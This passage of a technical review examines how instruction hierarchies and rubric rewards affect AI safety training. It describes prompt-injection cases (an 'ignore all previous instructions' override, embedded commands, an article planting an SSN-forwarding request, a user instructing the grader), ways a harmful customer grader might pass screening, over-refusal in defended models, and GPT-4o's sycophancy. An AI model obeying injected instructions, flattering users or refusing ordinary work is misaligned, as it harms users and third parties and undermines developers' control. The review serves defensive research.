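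The size of a measured improvement can also depend on the judge. When OpenAI tested the helpfulness-only model on unsafe WildChat prompts, three automated tools rated 69%, 74% and 86% of its answers as safe. For the model trained with rule-based rewards, all three ratings were between 95% and 96%. The measured reduction in unsafe answers therefore ranged from fewer than 10 percentage points to nearly 27, depending on the tool.

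## Experiments on whose instructions take priority

The training methods described so far add safety through a label, a written policy or a judge that recognises harm. An instruction hierarchy instead specifies who may set the criteria for an answer. The developer's policy outranks the user, so a rubric generator that followed the hierarchy would drop any user criteria that conflict with that policy.

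Most experiments on this idea train the model that answers, not the model that writes or applies the rubric. They test whether a model can learn to prioritize instructions according to who gave them, which a rubric generator would also have to do.

### Levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, sorts instructions into six levels. In the table, "operator" means what OpenAI calls the developer.

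| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root rules |
| Operator | The operator's messages, and some defaults | Root and system rules |
| User | The user's messages, and some defaults | Any level above |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | Any level above, even by implication |
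| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Ignored unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. If two conflict, the model should default to inaction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* contrasts a request for help making a bomb, which a hard rule forbids, with a request to be roasted, which the model should generally grant despite a lower-ranked policy against abuse.

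An instruction can also stop applying because a later message at the same level replaces it or because it looks like a mistake. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level text, including a user's moral or logical arguments, influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", though the description of root rules now puts less weight on physical harm and more on privacy and the law. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Ranked rules are probably easier to turn into a filter for grading criteria, but a description of good character might help more with harms that no rule anticipates.

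### A rule for dropping criteria

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the hierarchy a formal definition. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible answers and $C_i$ the set of answers that the $i$-th role would accept, starting with the highest. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

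Each role narrows the set of acceptable answers, unless that would leave none. In that case, the model ignores the role's conflicting demand.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN and wants the reply in Spanish. No answer satisfies both roles, so a literal reading of the formula discards the user's whole message, including the harmless request for Spanish. Guo and colleagues explain that only the conflicting instructions should be dropped, so it makes more sense to apply the test to one instruction at a time. The model should then refuse in Spanish.

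A rubric pipeline could use the same test to select criteria. It would remove conflicting items before adding up the scores, so a safety item would no longer have to outweigh everything the user wants.

### Four cases

The table applies the test to four prompts. The first adapts an example from the Model Spec, the second and third use the request for a scam message, and the fourth is a task to translate text that contains an instruction.

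| Case | Criteria kept, highest authority first | Criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A system rule against a user request | Operator: gives hints, not the solution. User: goes step by step | User: solves the problem |
| A harmful request with no system rule | Developer: does not help with fraud | User: asks for money, has a believable sender, gives a reason to act today |
| A prompt that instructs the grader | Developer: does not help with fraud. User: under 50 words | User: writes the scam message, never declines, gets full marks for starting with "Sure" |
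| Quoted text that reaches the generator | User: translates the whole text into Spanish | Quoted text: outputs only a given command |

In the first case, an operator runs a maths tutor for school pupils and forbids it from giving full solutions. A pupil tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem step by step. The answer OpenAI marks as compliant offers to work through the problem "step by step together" and asks the pupil for an equation. This meets the part of the request that the operator's rule allows. A rubric written from the pupil's message alone would score the full solution higher, but OpenAI marks that solution as a violation.

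The second case depends on whether the generator has the developer's policy. Without it, no instruction outranks the user's, so the rubric still gives the scam message a score of 1 and a refusal 0. With the policy, the user's three items are removed and the scores reverse. But the checklist pipeline also adds a universal item about addressing the request. If that item and a safety item each have a weight of 100, the scam message and the refusal both score 100/200, and the model gets no signal to prefer the refusal. The policy must therefore override the universal item too. The developer would also need a criterion for a good refusal, because gibberish would pass the safety item as well.

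As with the first-aid email and the counterfeit bank email, the same items would suit an honest message, such as a charity appeal, so the generator would find no conflict with a rule against fraud if it checked each item separately. The pipeline therefore has to compare the policy with the request itself before breaking it into criteria.

In the third case, the user's scam request also describes a good answer. "A good answer is under 50 words" just asks for a short answer, and a refusal can be short, so that criterion stays. "A good answer never declines" conflicts with the policy, so it is removed. The demand for full marks, however, is addressed to the judge. It doesn't strictly conflict with the fraud rule, since a refusal could start with "Sure", but it should be removed because users have authority over what they ask the model to do, not over how the developer scores the result. The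 same applies to harmless prompts, where such a demand could earn full marks for a poor answer.

The fourth case comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024). The system message is a request to translate text into Spanish, and the text contains an instruction to output only a certain command. The baseline model output the command, while the model trained on the hierarchy translated the text. A rubric generator that made the baseline model's mistake would turn the embedded instruction into a criterion, and training would then reward models for obeying it.

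This case is harder when the text isn't in quotation marks, as often happens. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email that summarises it. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. Because the article is unquoted in the user's message, the request has the user's own authority. In the compliant answer, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the odd request and asks whether the user meant it. A good rubric would reward asking and penalise forwarding anything before that, but the generator couldn't write it from the order of authority alone. It would also have to infer that the user might have included the request by mistake.

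### Training models to respect the order

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to train a model to follow a hierarchy of instructions. The hierarchy had three main levels: the operator's system message, the user's message, and text from tools or websites. They built two kinds of training example. In *context synthesis*, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into parts and spread the parts across the levels. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request, and so to follow lower-level instructions that fit with higher ones. In *context ignorance*, they added a lower-level message meant to override a higher one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level message. If there was no way to proceed, it learned to refuse.

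They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained only on the ordinary data. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and robustness to kinds of attack left out of the training data improved by up to 34%. Stating the hierarchy in the system message without the extra training was much less effective.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, were among the attacks left out of training, yet robustness to them rose by over 30%. According to the description of the tests, the jailbreaks were in the system message, the level that the model had been trained to prioritize most. If so, following the hierarchy would have made them more effective, and the improvement probably reflects a general tendency to reject text that looks like an attack. The over-refusal results also suggest this. The trained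 model did almost as well as the baseline on most tests of harmless instructions, but worse on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks and on innocent questions about the system message.

IH-Challenge, a more recent OpenAI data set for reinforcement learning, bases the reward on criteria that the user can't change. Each task starts with a higher-priority instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN" or "output valid JSON", and a short Python program that checks whether an answer obeys it. The researchers write and test the program before any lower-priority message exists. During training, an attacking model with no safety guardrails writes that message, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on whether the answer passes the check. The reward is the program's result for the final answer. Even if the attacker's message redefines a good answer, as in the third case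 above, the program checks only whether the answer obeys the original instruction.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way, mixing in a small set of other tasks to preserve its general abilities. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models, with cash bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model, and 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own outputs for violations. An attacking model trained specifically against this defence still found more successful attacks over time.

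A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. One family of tasks therefore contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential, where refusing counts as a failure. Removing this family made the model slightly more robust, but its average score on over-refusal tests fell from 0.95 to 0.83 and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61. With the full data set, the model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in chat still fell from 71% to 66%.

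In the test most relevant to harmful requests, which was outside the training tasks, Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message and gave the model difficult, safety-sensitive conversations. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of helpfulness. Training on rules about PINs and file formats had made the model better at applying a written policy on harm. Each conversation came with the policy for its own category of harm, but a single general policy worked as well. This is fairly strong evidence that a model trained to prioritise higher-ranked instructions when the rules are trivial will also do so when they are serious, at least when the serious rule is in its context.

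Hiera-Suite, another 2026 data set, pairs system and user messages that either agree or conflict. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Hiera-Suite uses hierarchical rubrics to improve the answers and then trains models on the improved answers. Of these experiments, this comes closest to choosing criteria by authority. The paper's own method uses no judge. It runs a Python program for each of two text-processing instructions to produce the two answers in a preference pair. For example, if the system message asked for capitals and the user asked for lower case, the programs could produce both versions exactly, and the system message would determine which one to prefer.

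DPO normally treats all preference pairs alike, whether the rejected answer broke a formatting rule or a safety rule. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the severity of the violation in the loss, counting violations of higher-level rules as more severe. It also extends the hierarchy to five levels.

### Different rewards for users and tools

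In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the reward for a tool-using agent depends on whether harmful instructions come from the user or from a tool's output. If the user is malicious, the agent earns the reward only if it calls no tool and a classifier recognises its answer as a refusal. If a tool's output contains malicious instructions, the agent must warn the user and wait for a yes or no. It must also ask before carrying out an innocent but risky request, such as deleting files. If a request is neither malicious nor risky, the agent should act on it, and stopping to ask earns nothing.

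The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on threats from users alone or from both users and tools. The table's second column gives the score on their own test of malicious requests. InjecAgent tests attacks through tool outputs, and a lower score is safer. BFCL and BFCL-Live measure accuracy on ordinary tool use.

| Model and training | Malicious users | InjecAgent | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
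|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, user threats | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, before | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B, user threats | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
| 14B, user and tool threats | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

Training the larger model to refuse malicious users made its score four times as bad on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions in tool outputs. Only training on both malicious users and malicious tool outputs fixed this. A reward that handles harmful user requests well may therefore leave an agent vulnerable to the same requests when they appear in a web page.

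Sha and colleagues conclude that their agents stay useful. The fully trained 14B model improved from 75.0 to 94.6 on their own test of useful behaviour, but it dropped sharply on the two public tests, by 28 and 33 points. Its safety gains were also uneven. On Agent SafetyBench, a public set of risky requests, it rose only from 31.9 to 43.5, while the version trained on user threats alone reached 88.8.

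The user's yes or no works much like the delegation of authority in the Model Spec, because a tool's suggestion counts only if the user adopts it. In training, the environment chose the user's reply at random, and after a yes the agent earned its reward by going ahead. Rewarding the agent for this is reasonable if only the user is at risk, but the user's approval doesn't make an action safe if it would harm someone else.

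### When the operator asks for harm

A hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, so it stops harm only if a higher-level instruction forbids it. Suppose an operator runs a debt-collection service, and its system message tells the model to make people believe they will be arrested tonight unless they pay. The user asks for today's messages. The operator and the user want the same thing, so their instructions don't conflict. A rubric generator that follows the hierarchy would write criteria that reward effective threats, and these harmful criteria would have the operator's authority as well as the user's. In the three-level hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues used, the operator's message ranks highest, so no other instruction could overrule it.

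A natural reply is to place the developer's policy above both. In one OpenAI example, an operator has told a library assistant that it can output any book in full. When a user asks for the text of a book, the compliant response is to decline and offer a summary, because a root rule protects creators' rights. In another example, a system message announcing a "safety testing mode" does not unlock prohibited content. With a root rule against fraud or threats, the debt-collection rubric would lose its harmful criteria in the same way as the scam rubric.

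I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it moves most of the work into the policy.

OpenAI instructs its models to refuse only when the chain of command requires it. If no rule covers a harm, neither a model nor a rubric generator has grounds to override the operator's and the user's criteria.

The generator also has to detect that a request breaks the policy, or it will keep all of the user's criteria. This is easy when the rule concerns a PIN but hard when it concerns fraud, so Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks, which a program can't grade objectively, out of their training tasks.

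The results also suggest that training a model to side with the developer against an operator is harder than training it to side with the developer against a user. On a set of conversations from earlier attacks on OpenAI's models, training raised the score from 0.84 to 0.95 when the developer's system message conflicted with a user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when an operator conflicted with a user. The score stayed at 0.86 when the system message conflicted with an operator. Not all of these conflicts involved harm, but the developer's priority over the operator is what matters when an operator makes a harmful request.

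### Agents and the limits of refusal

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to basing agent safety on refusal at all. When a chatbot is asked to write a scam message, withholding the text prevents the harm, because the harm is in the text. An agent's command to delete an account may look ordinary, and whether it is harmful depends on what the user authorised and where the instruction came from. Refusal is too coarse because it blocks the whole task, while the safe course is usually to do the task without exceeding what the user authorised.

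They write $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority an action $a$ uses and $A$ for the authority the user granted. They call an action safe if it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within the grant ($\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$), and doesn't obey a malicious request or an injected instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. One agent uses a tool limited to that folder, and another uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both comply with a harmless request, so a test that records only refusal and compliance gives them the same score, even though the second exceeded its permission.

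Li and Zhao support the argument with earlier experiments. In one, models trained to resist injected instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. They had apparently learned to react to suspicious wording. A defended model carried out 78% of attacks that lacked the usual warning signs, such as a request to delete an account presented as a "QA" demonstration, while the base model refused. Li and Zhao therefore want a separate program to check each action against the permissions the user granted before the action runs. The program would then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

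Their stronger claim, that training on inputs and outputs cannot make an agent's actions safe, goes too far because it assumes the model never sees the limits of its authority. An operator can write those limits into the prompt. Shen's agents were given a limit on external requests, and after training with a penalty they respected it most of the time. GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal test of injected instructions also rose from 0.44 to 1.00 after training on IH-Challenge, although that test uses a fixed set of attacks. A rubric generator that received the permissions the user granted could add a criterion such as "uses only the folder named in the request".

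An external check also has gaps. Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to specify authority for open-ended tasks. If someone gives an agent full use of their own phone and asks it to send the scam message to strangers, the agent can comply without exceeding its permissions. Li and Zhao's third condition rules this out because the request is malicious, but a program that only compares permissions cannot detect the malice.

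## What deployed training systems show

Companies that train commercial models publish less about their rewards than researchers do. Their documents can confirm that they follow a practice, and occasionally that something went wrong. But the documents rarely include reward weights or tests of removing a single reward, so it is hard to tell how much any one reward affected a model's refusals.

### Rubrics in production models

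At least one large developer, DeepSeek, trains its main models on general tasks with a separate rubric for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a final training stage that used GRPO on a mixture of reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment". Fixed rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a language model judged the responses, and each prompt had its own rubric. DeepSeek spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining, so this stage was probably a substantial part of the model's development.

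DeepSeek does not explain who or what wrote the rubrics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier research judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that wrote part of its own rubric. Its instructions supplied some general criteria, and the model added others specific to the query, chose their weights, and gave the answer an overall score from 1 to 10. A developer could put a safety rule among the general criteria, but the judge would still set how much weight the rule carried against the user's wishes. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it used this judge for V3.2.

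*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with the model in training, which judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judging together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human annotations. For harmful requests, though, errors could build up: if training weakened the model's tendency to refuse, the same weakened model would score later refusals. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the finished V4-Flash judged safety prompts somewhat less accurately with its own rubrics, though label errors may explain most of the drop.

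The final V4 model learns from rubrics only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, then trains one student to match their output probabilities on text that the student writes. If a specialist in general requests had learned to write scam messages, the student could learn to write them too without receiving a rubric score. A specialist trained to refuse could counteract this if it taught the student on harmful prompts, but DeepSeek does not list all the specialists.

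Neither account of DeepSeek's post-training explains what happens to harmful prompts. The company may filter them out, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with toxic conversations, or grade responses to them with rubrics that reward refusal. V3.2's "human alignment" data could well include safety examples. The omission is only weak evidence that DeepSeek neglects safety training, because both accounts focus on ability and efficiency.

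The version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so even a moderately weighted safety item would weaken any push towards fulfilling harmful requests. DeepSeek also keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but varies its strength by subject and does not report the value used for general tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gives more detail about safety in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Kimi K2 also judges its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs. Some of its rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and staff write others for particular contexts. With the fixed rubrics, K2 can therefore consider a concern that the user never mentioned. Moonshot can mark rubrics as mandatory, but an answer that fails one doesn't automatically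 lose the comparison, because K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors".

Moonshot uses a separate procedure for harmful requests within the same reinforcement learning programme. Staff write prompts about risks such as violence and fraud, and an attacking model disguises them as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. A target model answers, and a judge uses a rubric for that task to decide whether the attack got past the target model's safeguards. A scam message would count as a safety failure even if it gave the user everything they wanted.

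| Model | Criteria for open-ended tasks | Judge | Published treatment of harmful prompts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A rubric for each prompt, author unnamed | A language model | None described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubrics, author unnamed | The model in training | None described |
| Kimi K2 | Fixed rubrics and staff-written rubrics | The model in training | Attack prompts with a pass-or-fail judge |

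Moonshot's own safety tests suggest that K2 kept its ability to refuse direct harmful requests. It passed every direct test about crime, compared with 99.2% for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 99.6% for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-0324. When an attacker revised the prompt repeatedly, K2's pass rate on crime fell to 57.6%, Qwen's to 53.0% and DeepSeek's to 21.2%. These lower rates are consistent with a set of 66 prompts, in which case K2 would have passed only three more than Qwen. The three models differ in far more than their rewards, so the results don't show what the rubrics contributed.

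Moonshot also uses rubrics to choose examples for supervised training. It generates tool-use tasks, writes a rubric for each, and keeps only the attempts that meet the rubric. If a harmful task were included with an ordinary rubric, this filter would discard refusals and keep successful attempts. That may be rare because Moonshot creates the tasks itself, but the risk would be greater for a company that applied the same filter to real users' requests.

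These reports confirm that companies use rubric rewards in production, but not that any company trains on harmful prompts with criteria taken only from the request. Production rewards can also include a score based on safety policy, as in the safe-completion training OpenAI used for GPT-5.

### Graders that customers write

Some companies have let customers write the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which a customer uploads prompts and defines a grader. OpenAI then uses the grader's scores to train a copy of the reasoning model o4-mini for that customer. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same kind of training for o4-mini on Microsoft's platform.

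A grader can be a simple program or a language model with written instructions. OpenAI's graders return a score from 0 to 1, and customers can combine several. In one example, a fictional company wants a model to answer questions about its security practices. Half the reward depends on whether the model picks the right label, and the other half depends on GPT-4o's score for the explanation. The training file can include extra fields for the grader to read, so a customer could attach a different rubric to every prompt.

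OpenAI does not describe adding a safety term to the customer's reward. It relies mainly on checks before and after training. An automated system screens the training and test files when a job starts. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including threats, hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. A customer who pauses a job gets a snapshot of the model, which must also pass safety screening.

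The guide describes no check of the grader's instructions, so a harmful grader might go undetected if the prompts look harmless. Suppose every prompt in the training file requests a message asking someone to pay an invoice, and the grader gives full marks to messages that invent a legal threat. Screening the prompts might not catch this. If OpenAI's customer put the grading criteria in the training file, the screening might cover them, but OpenAI doesn't specify which fields it screens.

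Testing the finished model is the stronger safeguard, since it doesn't depend on guessing what a model will learn from a grader. Testing could still miss a narrow change. If a category had 200 test prompts and four concerned payment scams, a model that failed all four would have failed only 2% of the category. Scam messages may also fit the categories badly. OpenAI defines "illicit" content as advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, but a scam message is a tool for fraud, not advice about it. Another category, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, has the same limitation if OpenAI applies it literally.

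OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed so that they can add suitable training data and try again. This helps honest customers fix accidental damage, but it could also help a dishonest one adjust the data until the model passes. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests. It does not give pass thresholds or error rates for the screening, so outsiders can't tell how often a harmful grader produces a model that passes.

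The base model's refusals also offer some protection, because OpenAI warns that the method cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate on a task.

OpenAI is closing its reinforcement fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to new training jobs on May 7, 2026, and active customers lose it on January 6, 2027. OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini, the only model the service supported, and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, which would end reinforcement fine-tuning in practice before the January deadline.

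### Agents that revise until they pass

A user can also supply a rubric that affects a model's output without training the model. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a user writes a document that explains how to score each criterion. An agent does the work, and a grader checks the result in a separate context window so that the agent's account of its choices doesn't influence the verdict. The grader reports which criteria passed and failed, and the agent revises its work.

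In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) use the product to write a research brief with citations. The grader opens every link and checks every quotation, then sends the brief back until it passes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature as a public beta, describes a writing tool that scores drafts against a publication's editorial principles and returns only those that pass. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a similar command that lets a user state a goal. Whenever the model tries to stop, an evaluator checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, sends the model back to work, until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit.

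If the goal is a convincing scam message, an evaluator that checks only the stated goal would send a refusal back, much as a judge with a request-derived rubric would give it a low score. But the loop doesn't update the model's weights, so any pressure to comply ends with the session and doesn't affect other users.

The repeated attempts could still matter. If an agent had a 3% chance of fulfilling a harmful request on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance that it would do so at least once would be about 14% over five attempts and 46% over twenty. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again, or the grader's feedback may make it more likely to comply.

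The grader is assigned to compare the work with the user's rubric, so protection against harmful requests has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's refusal training, the grader's safety training, or a separate filter. A safety criterion in the rubric would be a poor substitute, because the person who wants the harmful output also writes the rubric. The developer would need to let a refusal end the loop regardless of the rubric. The published customer examples involve tasks such as editing and document review, so they don't show how the agents respond to harmful goals.

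### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of one reward weakening another in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

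The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

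OpenAI published no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid answer 0.20 ahead of a flattering one. User ratings give the flattering answer back 0.15, and another change gives it 0.10. With either change alone, the candid answer stays ahead. With both, its lead is

$$0.20 - 0.15 - 0.10 = -0.05$$

and training starts to favour flattery, although nobody reduced the primary reward. A safety item in a weighted rubric fails in the same way when the user's items together outweigh it. In both cases, a signal that reflects what users want overcomes another that was supposed to restrain it.

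Ratings, however, come from many users after they have read an answer, so the model learns what tends to please people in general. Criteria derived from a single prompt are set before anyone has read an answer, and they can specify exactly what harmful help should contain. The GPT-4o users also hadn't necessarily asked for flattery, and the flattery mainly put the users themselves at risk, whereas a scam message harms someone else. OpenAI did not report that the update made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

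OpenAI's tests missed the failure partly because they had the same bias as the reward. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a rubric-trained model only with more rubrics derived from requests, since fulfilling harmful requests would score well in both training and testing.

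OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of them covered sycophancy. If the GPT‑4o update had begun writing scam messages on request, these tests would have been more likely to catch that than sycophancy, at least when the requests were openly malicious. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and build more guardrails. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.
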